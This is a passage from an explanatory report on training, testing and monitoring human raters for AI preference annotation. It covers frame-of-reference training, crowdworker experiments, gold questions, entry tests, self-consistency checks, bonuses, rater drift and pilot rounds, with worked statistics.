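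When the guidelines change, someone has to recheck the gold set. If the designers later decide that an essay-length answer to a one-line question is a serious fault in itself, A may still win the original pair, but perhaps only slightly, and the written reason will be incomplete. If the old item stays in use, raters will learn one standard from the guidelines and another from the examples. Keeping the rule in its own field makes the affected items easy to find.

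### Frame-of-reference training

The best-studied way of teaching with gold examples is frame-of-reference training, which Bernardin and Buckley proposed in 1981 for people who appraise employees. Trainers at the time mostly taught raters to recognise their own biases, such as letting one good quality raise every score. That approach reduced the biases, but Rosales Sánchez and colleagues note that it could also make ratings less accurate. A rater taught to distrust uniformly high scores may mark down an employee who deserves them.

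In frame-of-reference training, the trainer first explains what each part of the scale means. Raters then score a sample performance, such as a video of someone at work, and justify their scores. The trainer reveals and explains the score that experts agreed on, and the group discusses the gaps between that score and their own. They then repeat the exercise with another example. The aim is to give all raters the same idea of what good and bad work looks like. For preference annotation, the sample performance would be a pair of responses and the agreed score would be the gold answer.

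Two reviews have combined the experiments on this method. *Rater training for performance appraisal* (Woehr and Huffcutt, 1994) compared four kinds of rater training, and *Rater training revisited* (Roch, Woehr and colleagues, 2012) updated it with more than four times as many studies. Rosales Sánchez and colleagues give the average effect on accuracy as d = 0.83 in the earlier review and d = 0.50 in the later one, where d is the difference between trained and untrained raters in standard deviations. If accuracy follows a bell curve, the average trained rater would be more accurate than about 80% of untrained raters by the first figure and about 69% by the second.

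The lower figure deserves more weight because it rests on far more studies. The two reviews may also differ because they used different measures of accuracy, and Roch and colleagues found that training does not improve all of these equally. Borman's differential accuracy, one of the two measures that improved most, reflects how well a rater's scores for different people follow the pattern of the experts' scores. That is encouraging for preference annotation, where raters only have to put two responses in the right order, so it doesn't matter whether they are generous or harsh overall.

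Even d = 0.50 may overstate the effect of training, because many of the experiments compared trained raters with control groups that did very little. McCusker and Hauenstein (2017), in *Rater training*, used a more demanding control group and tested the parts of the method separately. Teaching raters the content of the standard increased their agreement with each other but did not make them more accurate than the control group. Repeated practice at rating did improve accuracy, and feedback on the practice ratings increased the gain. A developer who measured only agreement would have credited the teaching and might have cut the practice to save time.

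Rosales Sánchez and colleagues found a similar gap between knowing a standard and applying it. They assigned 85 psychology students to five groups, one of which had no training. Frame-of-reference training, combined with lessons on the components of job performance, raised scores on a quiz about performance and its components. But the group that also learned about biases and practised observation came closest to the experts' ratings of an employee's tasks. The comparison is rough because each group had only 15 to 19 students.

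Trials with surgeons have been less encouraging. Maniar's *The effect of rater training on the reliability and validity* reports a randomised trial in which 47 surgeons received either frame-of-reference training or none before assessing trainees' suturing and knot-tying. It found no significant effect on the assessment tools. *Rater Training in Medical Education*, a review of such studies, describes another trial in which 44 surgeons took either a short or a longer version of the training. Accuracy was 80% with the short version and 88% with the longer one, a difference too small to be statistically significant with so few people. Surgeons may already share much of the standard before training, which leaves less for it to add. The same could be true of experienced preference raters who move to a new project with familiar guidelines.

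### Experiments with crowdworkers

Frame-of-reference training usually puts a trainer and a few raters in a room. Preference annotation often involves hundreds or thousands of people working alone, so experiments with crowdworkers come closer to its conditions, even when the task is different.

Doroudi and colleagues gave Mechanical Turk workers questions that took several web searches to answer. Each worker went through one of four kinds of training, or none, and then tried five test questions. The accuracy figures cover workers who finished all five.

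| Training | Accuracy | Share who finished | Average training pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 38% | $0 |
| Solving two extra questions | 55% | 19% | $2.43 |
| Solving two questions, then seeing an expert's solution to each | 52% | 19% | $2.44 |
| Reading two expert solutions | 61% | 39% | $0.20 |
| Checking two other workers' solutions | 56% | 29% | $1.00 |

Reading expert solutions gave the best results and was also the cheapest form of training. The comparison between reading and no training is the most trustworthy in the table because nearly equal shares of workers finished in those two groups. In the groups that solved extra questions, four in five workers dropped out, and those who stayed may have been unusually persistent.

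Workers gained surprisingly little from trying a question and then seeing the expert's solution, which is how many people would design a lesson with gold items. To find out why, Doroudi and colleagues examined the workers' mistakes. A common error was to submit an intermediate result as the final answer. Workers who had compared their own attempts with an expert's made this error least often, so they had learned something. The researchers suspect that these workers looked only at what they had got wrong and ignored the rest of the solution, as students do with returned homework. The researchers also suggest that workers who got the training questions right may have concluded that they were doing well enough and put in less effort.

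This seems to contradict McCusker and Hauenstein's finding that practice with feedback is what improves accuracy. The difference may lie in what raters do after they see the answer. In frame-of-reference training, they have to discuss the gap between their score and the agreed one. Doroudi's workers could click past the expert's solution, and nobody paid them to read it. Doroudi and colleagues propose, but did not test, asking workers how the expert's approach compared with their own. For preference raters, that could mean choosing a response, reading the gold answer and the reason for it, and then writing a sentence on what they had weighed differently before seeing the next pair.

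In a second experiment, they asked workers to check two solutions by other workers, one short and one long. This worked about as well as reading expert solutions. In the first experiment, longer peer solutions tended to teach better, but whether a solution reached the right answer made no clear difference. The finding about correctness should not carry over to preference annotation. A failed search can still demonstrate good technique, but much of what raters learn from a gold item is its answer, so a wrong answer will teach them the wrong standard.

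Clark, August and colleagues (2021) report a much weaker effect in *All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold*. They asked crowdworkers whether short stories, news articles and recipes came from a person or from GPT-3, then a leading language model. Untrained workers were right 50% of the time, no better than guessing. Other workers first received one of three kinds of training. Some read longer instructions on which features to look for. Some guessed the source of three practice texts and saw the answer and an explanation after each guess. The rest did the same with pairs of texts, one written by a person and one by the model.

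Accuracy rose to 52% with instructions, 55% with practice texts and 53% with pairs. Only the practice texts made a statistically significant difference overall, and that difference was not significant for stories, news or recipes separately. The practice texts also changed how people judged. In a sample of the workers' explanations, the share of comments about what the text meant rose from 25% to 50%, and comments about its form became less common.

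The workers' confidence grew much more than their accuracy. Untrained workers called a text "definitely" human or "definitely" machine-written about half the time, compared with about 65% of the time for workers who had seen practice texts. Agreement stayed close to chance, with Krippendorff's alpha never above 0.11. Alpha was highest among workers who had read the longer instructions and were judging stories, and their accuracy was 50%.

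Clark and colleagues' workers had to detect differences that may hardly have existed, and feedback on three texts could not create them. Preference raters are usually learning a rule that the developer has chosen and can explain, which should be easier. Still, the experiment is a warning against judging a training session by how sure raters feel afterwards. It also suggests that gold items will help least where raters can't see the relevant difference for themselves. For example, a rater who doesn't know that hot water kills yeast will learn it from the bread item, but will be no better at spotting a false claim about tyre pressure.

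### What raters copy from examples

People learn more from a set of examples than its makers intend. Le and colleagues tested how the mix of correct answers in training affects workers' judgments. Workers judged whether products in an online shop's search results matched what the customer probably wanted. They chose from four labels, and "not matching" was correct for about 83% of the test items. The researchers trained five groups, varying the share of training items for which "not matching" was correct from 8% to 84%. Whenever workers got a training item wrong, they saw the correct answer and the reason for it.

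The workers learned the mix of labels in the training examples as well as the reasons for them. Average individual accuracy rose steadily with the share of "not matching" items in training, from 69% in the group that saw the fewest to 79% in the group whose training matched the real data. This is weak evidence for realistic training sets, because a worker who labelled everything "not matching" without looking would have scored about 83%.

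Taking the majority vote on each item changed the order of the groups. The group with the most even mix, in which "not matching" and "matching" each made up a little under half of the training items, had the most accurate votes, at 87.67%. The group with the realistic mix reached 85%. Le and colleagues explain that workers who expect one label are likely to miss the items that deserve another. If most of them miss the same item, they outvote anyone who labels it correctly. Only 17 to 37 workers in each group passed the training, so the gap may partly reflect who happened to be in which group.

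The better mix therefore depends on how the developer will use the labels. A developer who buys one label per pair and uses it unchanged might do better with a realistic mix. One who combines several labels per pair has more reason to prefer an even mix. The even mix also looks safer for training a reward model, which averages over many labels too.

In preference annotation, the developer can balance how often the first and second responses win by shuffling their order. It is harder to balance other features that might distinguish the winners, such as length. Suppose a teaching set has 20 pairs and the longer response wins 16 of them. A rater who always picks the longer response will match the gold answer 80% of the time and may never discover that length isn't the standard. If the longer response wins ten pairs instead, the same rater will match it only 50% of the time and soon notice that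 picking by length doesn't work.

Developers can check for such shortcuts before any rater sees the set. For each simple rule a rater might adopt, such as picking the longer response, the one with bullet points, the more cautious one or the one with more technical terms, they can count how often it gives the gold answer. If a rule does so in much more than half of the pairs, the set needs more pairs in which it fails. Companion items like the warm-water version of the bread question are an easy way to add them. Sometimes the standard does favour a feature; longer responses, for example, may win more often in the real data because they are more complete. Even then, the teaching set should include enough exceptions to show raters that they should judge completeness rather than length.

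Raters may copy the examples even when told not to. Doroudi and colleagues told workers that the two expert solutions, which were 1,271 and 1,999 characters long, were more thorough than anything expected of them. Workers who had read the solutions still wrote longer notes, averaging 625 characters compared with 492 for untrained workers. The researchers think the length of the examples probably encouraged this. The copying may have done no harm here, since those workers were also the most accurate.

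Clark and colleagues point out that explanations help people focus on important features but may also restrict what they look for. If every written reason in the teaching set mentions factual errors, raters may stop noticing responses that ignore half of the prompt. Researchers can counter this by varying the rules that decide the items. They can also ask raters for their own reasons during training, as Clark and colleagues recommend, because raters may be using criteria that the researchers never intended. For example, a rater who picks A on the bread question "because it goes into more detail" has matched the gold answer, but not for the reason the item was meant to teach.

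### What raters believe about the system

A gold set also gives raters an impression of the model that wrote the responses, and that impression can affect their choices. Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues tested this effect with videos of a simulated self-driving car (*A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, 2025). One group first watched the car drive well, another watched it drift across lanes and crash, and a third saw neither video. All three groups then compared pairs of clips in which the car drove legally. In each pair, the car drove faster and with less margin for error in one clip and more cautiously in the other.

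Participants who had seen a video of the car crashing preferred the cautious clips more than those who had seen it drive well (p = 0.015). The effect was small. A randomly chosen participant from the crash group would be more cautious than one from the other group about 65% of the time, counting ties as half. Neither group differed significantly from the participants who had seen no video. The evidence is modest because the analysis covered 46 people per group and used only their answers given with extremely high confidence. It also concerns driving rather than text.

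Dandekar and colleagues argue that raters are often right to take a system's abilities into account. A road along a cliff edge is the better route for a perfect driver but a terrible one for a driver who sometimes swerves. If raters reward the cliff road because they assume perfect driving, training may produce a car that takes it and falls off. In a simulation, the researchers trained agents on choices by artificial raters with different beliefs about how often the agent would move at random. The best results generally came when the belief matched the truth, but with a 10% rate of random moves, agents did better when the raters assumed there would be none.

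The effect probably works differently for a chatbot's answer about bread, since the rater is judging a finished text and the model has nothing left to get wrong. Raters' beliefs about the model may matter more for how closely they check the answer. Someone who thinks the model seldom makes factual mistakes may accept the hot-water tip without checking it, while someone who expects mistakes everywhere may distrust A's accurate explanation because it is too technical to verify. The comparison with driving is much closer when raters judge an AI agent partway through a task, because a risky step may work out only if the agent can handle what comes next.

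Dandekar and colleagues recommend telling raters about the system's known limitations and showing them representative samples of its current behaviour, updated as training continues. They regard showing unfiltered behaviour as calibration, but consider it manipulation to hide failures in order to steer the labels.

A teaching set can't easily meet that requirement, because its pairs are chosen to be instructive and will include a higher share of dramatic errors and close calls than the model's ordinary work. Even a handful of examples can shift what people expect of a model. In Clark and colleagues' experiment, three practice texts lowered the share of texts that workers took to be human from about 65% to 56%. The developer could instead tell raters that the gold pairs were picked for teaching, and separately show them a random batch of the model's recent responses without answers.

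## Entry tests and hidden gold questions: checking raters against known answers

Raters can study a good teaching set and still fail to apply it, so developers also use gold items as tests. In a test, the developer withholds the answer and explanation that raters see in teaching, and records whether the rater reaches the answer alone. The same item can't both teach and test a rater, because someone who learned from the teaching set that hot water is the deciding factor in the bread question will pick A from memory.

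Exam boards in England train and test examiners in separate phases. *Online standardisation*, a report from the exam regulator Ofqual, describes a practice phase in which examiners mark students' work and can see the agreed mark and the reasons for it. In a later qualification phase, their marking determines whether they may start on live papers.

Preference annotation projects test raters at two stages. An entry test before the main work keeps out people who can't or won't apply the standard. A rater who concentrates on 20 test pairs may still be skimming by the thousandth ordinary pair, so developers also mix unmarked gold questions into the main work to catch people who stop trying after they pass.

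Entry tests and hidden gold questions both compare raters' answers with one the developer has fixed, so they can reveal a mistake that every rater makes, which agreement scores can't. But if the gold answer is wrong, good raters will look bad.

### How OpenAI selected raters from 2019 to 2022

OpenAI's early papers describe how the company checked its raters and how much agreement followed, but they are not a guide to current practice.

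For *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), OpenAI left quality control to the labelling company Scale AI, which sometimes compared raters' work with a small number of gold labels from the researchers. The researchers later found that a rater and a researcher picked the same text on only 38% of items in a summarising task and 44% in a sentiment task. Raters chose the best of four texts, so chance would give 25%.

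OpenAI supervised its next project much more closely. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) reports that raters had liked the earlier models' summaries, but researchers thought them fairly poor. The new raters compared two summaries of a Reddit post at a time. They first did paid training on a shared set of comparisons, and for some of these they immediately saw which summary the researchers had chosen and why. To stay on the project, raters had to meet minimums for speed and for agreement with the researchers.

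The researchers kept checking raters during the main work. Between 10 and 20% of each rater's comparisons came from a shared pool, which let the researchers calculate agreement and show raters where they had differed. The researchers also did the task themselves occasionally, discussed hard cases with raters in a chat room and on video calls, and dismissed the lowest performers.

On one set of comparisons, raters agreed with researchers 77% of the time and researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time, a difference within the margin of error. A developer can't expect raters to match one researcher much more often than another researcher would. Agreement between researchers fell to about 65% on the hardest comparisons and rose to about 95% on comparisons they had discussed with each other. Labels that one researcher assigns without discussion therefore make a poor answer key, because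 a colleague would disagree with many of them.

For InstructGPT, OpenAI hired about 40 raters through Scale AI and the freelancing site Upwork. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) lists four selection criteria:

1. How often the candidate agreed with researchers on which prompts and responses were sensitive, meaning that they could provoke strong negative feelings.
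2. How often the candidate agreed with researchers when ranking several responses to a prompt.
3. How well the candidate wrote responses to sensitive prompts, which researchers scored from 1 to 7.
4. Which topics and cultural groups the candidate felt comfortable judging sensitive speech about.

The researchers set soft cut-offs of 75% for both kinds of agreement and 6 out of 7 for the writing, but made the final choice by judgment because the last criterion has no right answer. The 75% cut-off was demanding if the ranking task was as hard as judging the earlier summaries, on which OpenAI's own researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time.

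Coyne finds a minor inconsistency in these criteria. In most of the project, the researchers looked for raters who would extend their own judgment, but the sensitivity test and the self-assessment seem to select for people who know things the researchers don't. The objection fits the self-assessment better, because the researchers wrote the answer key for the sensitivity test.

The selected raters agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. Raters in a second group, which OpenAI hired from the same companies without a screening test, agreed with each other 77.3% of the time. The comparison doesn't support the idea that screening made raters more consistent with each other. It doesn't show that screening backfired either, because only the selected raters produced training data, and the test chose people for agreeing with researchers, which neither figure measures.

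OpenAI also changed the standard after selecting its raters. They put helpfulness to the user first when labelling training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations. An entry test on the old priorities can't show whether a rater will follow the new ones, so raters need a new test after a change like this.

### Entry tests in later projects

Meta gave candidate annotators four tests for *Llama 2* (2023). In one, 80% of their answers on sensitive topics and response ranking had to match the company's criteria. In another, they graded and ranked responses in 31 questions that Meta's team had already answered, and passed if they agreed with the team on more than 26. *Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of what developers disclose about their training data, notes that these tests may not have applied to the people who supplied preference data. It found no information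 about this in Meta's follow-up work.

Some projects outside the largest chatbot companies have published more recent details of how they tested raters. For *PLLuM* (2025), a family of Polish language models, 70 people applied to be raters. Candidates rated and ranked 100 gold samples, and the developers selected raters based on their agreement with experts, clear written reasons and knowledge of the subject. *SafeTutors* (2026), which concerns AI tutors, used ten-item tests that 24 of 33 crowd raters passed.

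A short test can keep out people who guess, but it sorts the rest poorly. Before collecting training data for *HPSv3* (2025), a model that scores AI-generated images by how well people are likely to like them, the developers required candidates to judge at least 16 of 20 pairs correctly. If a rater has the same chance of matching the key on every pair, the chances of passing are:

| How often the rater matches the key in the long run | Chance of passing |
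|---|---|
| 50% (guessing) | 0.6% |
| 70% | 24% |
| 80% | 63% |
| 90% | 96% |

The answer key came from 20 professional artists with a "convergence rate" of 80%. If this means that a typical artist matched the agreed answer on 80% of pairs, more than a third of the artists would have failed the test. The test selected raters whose taste resembled the artists', but the developers imposed no fixed standard on them once they had passed, because they regarded preference as subjective.

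Stricter pass marks exclude more good raters. In *CounterCount* (2026), raters counted features in images, and the developers set the pass mark at 87.5%, or seven out of eight. They calculated that requiring a perfect score would have rejected about a fifth of excellent raters for a single mistake. For example, a rater who is right 97% of the time has only a 78% chance of getting all eight right.

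When a test has very few questions, an ordinary pass mark can require a perfect score. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026) describes a project in which German-speaking raters labelled TikTok comments about immigrants. The researchers mixed in attention checks, which tell the rater which answers to select and so test only whether the rater is reading. They set the pass mark at 80% and excluded one rater who passed two of three checks. With three checks, that pass mark allows no errors, so a rater who passes each check 95% of the time would still fail about one time in seven.

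Another rater in the same project passed the attention checks but had an average kappa of only 0.13 with the others on whether comments portrayed immigrants negatively. The researchers excluded this rater too. Attention checks can't detect someone who reads carefully but applies a different standard. Gold items on negative portrayal could have shown whether this rater or the rest of the group had misread the guidelines, which low agreement alone can't show.

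Attention checks suit descriptive annotation better, because raters can pass them whichever response they prefer. In their survey of five countries, Zhang and colleagues gave every participant ten training tasks with attention tests and removed people who failed two or more. Participants also explained each choice in writing during training, and about 28% of their choices afterwards. The researchers removed more than 350 people for repeated failures, including copied explanations and ones that seemed to come from an AI tool.

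### Why ordinary pairs make poor tests

The simplest way to check a rater is to have an expert label some of the same pairs and count how often the two agree. *How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) shows why this works badly for preferences. In the paper's model, a rater pays attention to a share η of items, choosing as a random member of the population would, and flips a coin on the rest.

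Suppose that on some pair an attentive rater picks the first response with probability p, and the expert picks it with probability q. They match if both pick the first response or both pick the second:

pq + (1 − p)(1 − q) = 1/2 + 2(p − 1/2)(q − 1/2)

Liu, Wang and colleagues define c as the average of 4(p − 1/2)(q − 1/2) over all pairs. An attentive rater then matches the expert with probability (1 + c)/2, and a coin flip matches with probability 1/2. Overall,

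P(match) = (1 + cη)/2

The value of c shows how clear-cut the pairs are. It is 1 if everyone, including the expert, would pick the same response, and 0 if people are evenly divided. If 77% of people favour the same response on every pair and the expert chooses like anyone else, c is about 0.3. It reaches 0.9 only if about 97% of people agree.

Suppose a developer wants to tell a rater who is always attentive (η = 1) from one who is attentive on 80% of items (η = 0.8). With c = 0.3, the first will match the expert on 65% of pairs and the second on 62%. A difference of three percentage points is easily lost in chance variation. To keep the risk of error at 5% for each rater, the usual approximation based on the normal distribution requires

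n = [1.645 × (√(p₀(1 − p₀)) + √(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₁ − p₀)]²

where p₀ and p₁ are the two match rates. For 0.62 and 0.65, n is about 2,800 pairs. With c = 0.9, the match rates are 86% and 95%, and about 107 pairs are enough. Grosser carelessness is easier to catch:

| Rater to tell apart from a fully attentive one | Pairs needed, c = 0.3 | Pairs needed, c = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Attentive on 80% of items | about 2,800 | about 107 |
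| Attentive on 50% of items | about 450 | about 24 |
| Always flips a coin | about 115 | about 7 |

Real datasets can fall between the two columns. In Stiennon and colleagues' training data, raters agreed with each other 72% of the time. If they were all attentive and an expert agreed with them at the same rate, c would be 0.44. Detecting the rater who is attentive on 80% of items would then take about 1,200 pairs.

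Liu, Wang and colleagues give lower estimates. They find that 100 to 500 pairs would reduce the combined risk of error to a reasonable level on three preference datasets (PKU, HelpSteer and UltraFeedback). A fourth, Skywork, needs far fewer because most of its preferences are clear.

These estimates are lower bounds and assume the examiner knows exactly how likely people are to prefer each response. Real experts know only which response they would choose. In the example where 77% of people favour the same response, the paper's formula gives a minimum of about 200 pairs for a combined risk of 10%, compared with 2,800 for one expert's labels. A gold set with answers settled in advance to always match the majority's would need about 680, even if the pairs were no clearer.

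Even a few hundred pairs is too many for an expert to recheck routinely. Liu, Wang and colleagues imagine a rater who labels 1,000 pairs a week. If an expert had to recheck several hundred of them each week, the company might as well hire experts to do the labelling, and it would then need a way to check the experts.

The model also treats every mismatch beyond the expected number as carelessness. The match rate at c = 0.3 is 62%, but a careful rater whose tastes differ a little from the expert's could easily have the same rate. For the same reason, the bread question is better for teaching than for testing. A careful rater can know that serious errors outweigh clarity and still wrongly think the hot-water tip is a small error.

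### Choosing clear questions with a reward model

Developers can make checks more efficient by choosing pairs in which one response is clearly better. Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, recommend hidden questions that have a nearly certain answer and look like the rest of the work. They find these questions with an existing reward model, whose rewards for the two responses give a predicted probability that people will prefer the first. Certainty is twice the distance between that probability and one half, so a prediction of 50% scores 0 and a prediction of 99% scores 0.98. The developer takes the highest-scoring pairs, and experts can then remove bad ones.

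The researchers tried this on six preference datasets, one of which used ratings from GPT-4. In most of them, the reward model's prediction matched the recorded choice for more than 90% of the most certain tenth of pairs. If attentive raters match the gold answers 90% of the time, c is 0.8. It would then take about 200 questions to catch a rater who is attentive on 80% of items, and about 40 to catch one who is attentive on half. The paper suggests using between a few tens and a hundred gold questions, which is enough to catch only serious carelessness.

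Liu, Cai and colleagues also ran an experiment with 90 raters on Prolific, a website for recruiting research participants. Each rater saw nine pairs of responses from a safety dataset and chose the safer response in each. Two of the nine pairs were checks. For 45 raters, these were gold questions that the reward model had picked. The other 45 saw the same two pairs with an added instruction to select a particular response. All raters knew they would get a bonus, worth half the base payment, only if they answered the checks correctly.

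The researchers then compared accuracy on the other seven pairs, using the choices already recorded in the dataset as the correct answers:

| Type of check | Accuracy of raters who passed | Accuracy of raters who failed | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gold questions | 92.2% | 81.1% | 11.1 points |
| Instructions to select a response | 90.3% | 83.3% | 7.0 points |

Gold questions separated better raters from worse ones by a wider margin, as the researchers had predicted. But the gaps differ by only about four points, and one question out of seven is worth 14 points. The comparison would be most precise if half of the raters in each group had failed, and even then the difference between the gaps would have a standard error of about five points, so it could easily be due to chance.

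The instructed checks may also have been at a disadvantage because the response that raters had to select was chosen at random, so it was sometimes the less safe one. In one example, raters had to select advice on humiliating a former partner online to pass the check, although the task was to choose the safer response. Some raters who failed may have read everything and followed the main instruction.

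The experiment measured how well the checks identified accurate raters on easy safety questions. It had no group without checks or without a bonus, so it can't show that gold questions made anyone work harder. The researchers also chose the other seven pairs for their clear answers, so the experiment doesn't show how well the checks would predict performance on close calls.

Very clear questions are good at detecting inattention but bad at detecting a misunderstood rule. If one response answers the question and the other is nonsense, even raters who put brevity above accuracy will pass. To test whether raters understand the guidelines, a developer needs pairs on which a likely misreading gives the wrong answer but the guidelines leave little doubt about the right one, such as a short answer with a dangerous error and a long one without it. A reward model is unlikely to find all of these pairs,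 because it learned from earlier raters' choices. If those raters rewarded length, some of its most confident predictions may only reflect that one response is much longer.

### Checking raters against themselves

Liu, Wang and colleagues propose a method that needs no expert. The developer repeats some pairs and measures each rater's self-consistency. The model allows for some honest inconsistency: on a pair that gets the rater's full attention, the rater guesses anew with probability δ, and half of those guesses match the earlier answer. The probability of a match is then

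P(match) = 1/2 + η(1 − δ)/2

This is the earlier formula with 1 − δ in place of c. If δ is 0.1, about 107 repeated pairs are enough to distinguish a fully attentive rater from one who is attentive on 80% of items. Disagreement in the population doesn't matter, because each rater is compared only with their own earlier answers.

The method depends on δ being small. Liu, Wang and colleagues think it should be, but the small study *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* found that participants repeated only 68% of their choices after three days. If those participants were fully attentive, δ was 0.64, and the same check would need about 1,900 repeated pairs. A shorter delay would probably raise the match rate, but partly because raters would remember their earlier choices.

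Self-consistency also can't reveal whether a rater understands the guidelines. Suppose δ is 0.1, c is 0.9, and the shorter response wins in half of the gold items:

| Rater | Matches own earlier answers | Matches gold answers |
|---|---|---|
| Attentive, reads the guidelines as intended | 95% | 95% |
| Attentive on 80% of items, otherwise flips a coin | 86% | 86% |
| Attentive, but thinks the shorter response should always win | 95% | about 50% |

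The third rater will choose B on the bread question today and next month, so this rater will pass a repeat check as easily as the first rater. Gold questions will reveal the problem within a few dozen items.

Some careless raters will also pass, because people in a hurry don't always answer at random. A rater who always clicks the first response will look perfectly consistent unless the developer swaps the order on the second showing, which makes every pair of answers conflict. A rater who always picks the longer response without reading will pass even if the order is swapped.

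Ghafouri and colleagues found that raters' inconsistency leaned in particular directions in two preference datasets, which also conflicts with the coin-flip model. When they dropped the most inconsistent raters, the majority verdict on whether something was harmful changed for 18.6% of prompts, and average ratings moved by more than 13 points on a 100-point scale. Dropping inconsistent raters may therefore shift the harm judgments as well as remove noise. That may be an improvement if the raters were careless, but if they were torn between two reasonable views, a project meant to learn what people think loses some of its evidence.

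Repeat checks are useful even in descriptive annotation, where no gold answer exists. In prescriptive annotation, they work best alongside gold questions. A rater who fails gold questions but answers repeated items consistently probably has a different standard and may benefit from an explanation. One who fails both checks is more likely to be tired, careless or unsure.

### Bonuses and recognised questions

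Developers can pay raters for passing checks as well as dismiss them for failing. Using a mathematical model in which raters weigh pay against effort, Liu, Wang and colleagues compare a fixed bonus for scoring above a pass mark with a payment that rises with every additional match. Both contracts approach the ideal result, in which the developer can observe effort directly, as the number of checked items n grows. The shortfall shrinks in proportion to 1/√(n log n) with the fixed bonus and 1/n with the per-match payment. Going from 100 to 400 checked items cuts the shortfall to a little under half with the fixed bonus and to a quarter with the per-match payment.

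The fixed bonus does worse because, as checks become more precise, raters can reduce their effort until it is only just enough to pass. But Liu, Cai and colleagues point out that a pass mark gives the company clearer control over the minimum effort. These results apply to idealised raters, and neither paper shows that either contract improved real preference data.

When a bonus depends on gold questions, errors in the checks cost raters money. With two gold questions, as in the Prolific experiment, a rater who gets each right 95% of the time will lose the bonus about one time in ten, and a rater who answers by flipping a coin will win it one time in four. A bonus for matching gold answers also pays raters to report someone else's opinions, which is a problem if the developer wants their own.

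Raters have a reason to find out which questions are used to check them. *All That Glitters Is Gold* (Checco, Bates and Demartini, 2018) shows that groups of colluding crowdworkers can exploit the limited size of a gold set. If 40 raters each answer 50 hidden questions a week from a set of 200, each question appears about ten times a week. Once raters recognise the hidden questions, they can answer them carefully and rush the rest, so their scores no longer reflect their ordinary work.

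Developers can enlarge the gold set, replace items regularly and avoid questions that look unusual. They can also have an expert check a random sample of finished work, which raters can't anticipate because the developer picks it afterwards. But a random sample consists of ordinary pairs, so it needs the large number of items calculated above. Clear questions give more information per item, but raters can spot them more easily.

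Gold questions can also be made visible to raters. *The challenge of variable effort crowdsourcing and how visible gold can help* tested gold questions that give workers feedback, in tasks such as marking objects in images. Testing workers both at the start and at regular intervals maintained quality better than doing either alone, and warnings and bonuses improved it further. The best version adjusted both the testing and the consequences to each worker's performance. Visible gold questions teach raters as well as test them, but a question can't be reused with a rater who has seen its answer. Objects in images have definite outlines, so feedback on them is easier to accept than feedback on which answer about bread is better.

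### Rater drift

Rater drift is a gradual change in the standard a rater applies. After weeks of reading long responses, for example, a rater may begin to penalize length more heavily than the guidelines specify. Agreement scores will show when one person drifts. But if the whole team drifts together, perhaps after discussing cases, agreement can stay high while the labels move away from the guidelines.

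A developer can't detect drift from raters' ordinary choices alone, because the material changes too. Raters may choose shorter responses more often in June than in May because either they have changed or the new model's long responses are worse. Gold items of stable difficulty remove this uncertainty.

Exam boards have used such items for years. In paper-based marking, an examiner sends samples of marked work to a team leader, including one about halfway through. On-screen marking allows more frequent checks. Ofqual's *Exam marking how technology is improving the quality of marking* (2018) explains that senior examiners select students' responses as "seeds", agree on a definitive mark for each, and decide how far an examiner's mark may differ from it. According to Ofqual's *Marking consistency metrics* (2016), seeds typically make up about 5% of the work, and examiners generally don't know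 when they will appear. Preference projects could use both seeds and tolerances. On a six-point scale, a developer might accept "slightly better" where the gold answer is "better", but not a preference for the other response.

If 5% of pairs are seeds, a rater who labels 1,000 pairs a week sees 50 of them. If the rater's true match rate falls from 95% to 85%, the expected weekly score falls from 47.5 to 42.5, and chance could hide much of the change in any one week. After four weeks, the expected scores are 190 and 170 out of 200, which are hard to confuse. The developer can therefore use seeds to detect a lasting change in one rater within about a month. A change across a whole team shows up sooner, because the developer can pool everyone's answers.

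Researchers have also studied drift in essay scoring for the US Advanced Placement English literature exam. *Monitoring Reader Performance and DRIFT in the AP® English Literature and Composition* (Wolfe, Myford and colleagues, 2007) compares methods of detecting it, using benchmark essays scored by many readers. Myford and Wolfe (2009) developed statistical indices that identify individual raters whose standards drift, and demonstrated them on the 2002 exam. Measurement Inc.'s *A New Study Examines Longitudinal Scoring Stability in a Large-Scale Assessment Program* describes a similar use of expert-scored responses to find out whether raters stay equally strict from one round of tests to the next and how changes affect students' scores.

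This work establishes how to look for drift more than how much to expect. *Marking consistency metrics an update* offers some reassurance, as it found that marking consistency in England was fairly stable between 2013 and 2017. But that finding covers the system as a whole, so individual examiners may still have drifted, and it doesn't show that seeding caused the stability.

Strictness, a major concern in exam scoring, matters less when raters compare two responses, since a strict rater marks down both. In preference annotation, the more important kind of drift is a change in how raters weigh one quality against another. A developer can detect this by grouping gold items by the rule that decides them and tracking each group separately. If raters start to fail pairs like the bread question, where a short answer contains a harmful error, but still do well on the rest, they are probably giving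 accuracy less weight. Fatigue would be more likely to lower scores in every group. *Rater Drift in Constructed Response Scoring via Latent Class Signal Detection Theory* (Park, 2011) applies a theory to exam scoring that makes a similar distinction, between how well raters can tell levels of quality apart and where they set the cutoffs between those levels.

Stiennon and colleagues watched for drift without using gold answers. In most batches, they included comparisons between summaries from the same early model and summaries written by people, and tracked how often raters preferred one source to the other. The rate stayed roughly constant. This check takes little work, but it can miss changes that cancel out. The overall rate may not move if half of the raters start to favour the model's summaries more and the other half less, or if raters start to care more about accuracy and less about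 style.

When scores on gold items fall, the developer must find out whether the raters have changed or the items have gone out of date. If one rater's score falls while the others hold steady, the rater is more likely to be the cause. Exam boards can respond to this by stopping an examiner and reassigning the work. If many good raters begin to miss the same item, the developer should recheck its answer against the current guidelines before correcting anyone.

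## Pilot rounds: how they are run and how much agreement they add

When many good raters miss the same gold item, the guidelines may be at fault. The developer runs a pilot round to find such faults before the main collection, when finding them takes less work. Several raters label the same small set of pairs, and the developer studies where they differ and corrects the guidelines.

An entry test checks only whether a rater can follow the guidelines, while a pilot also tests the guidelines themselves. Suppose eight raters try the bread question. If one picks B, that rater probably overlooked the hot water or misread a rule. If four pick B, the guidelines are probably unclear about how much a small error counts, and rejecting those four raters would not fix that.

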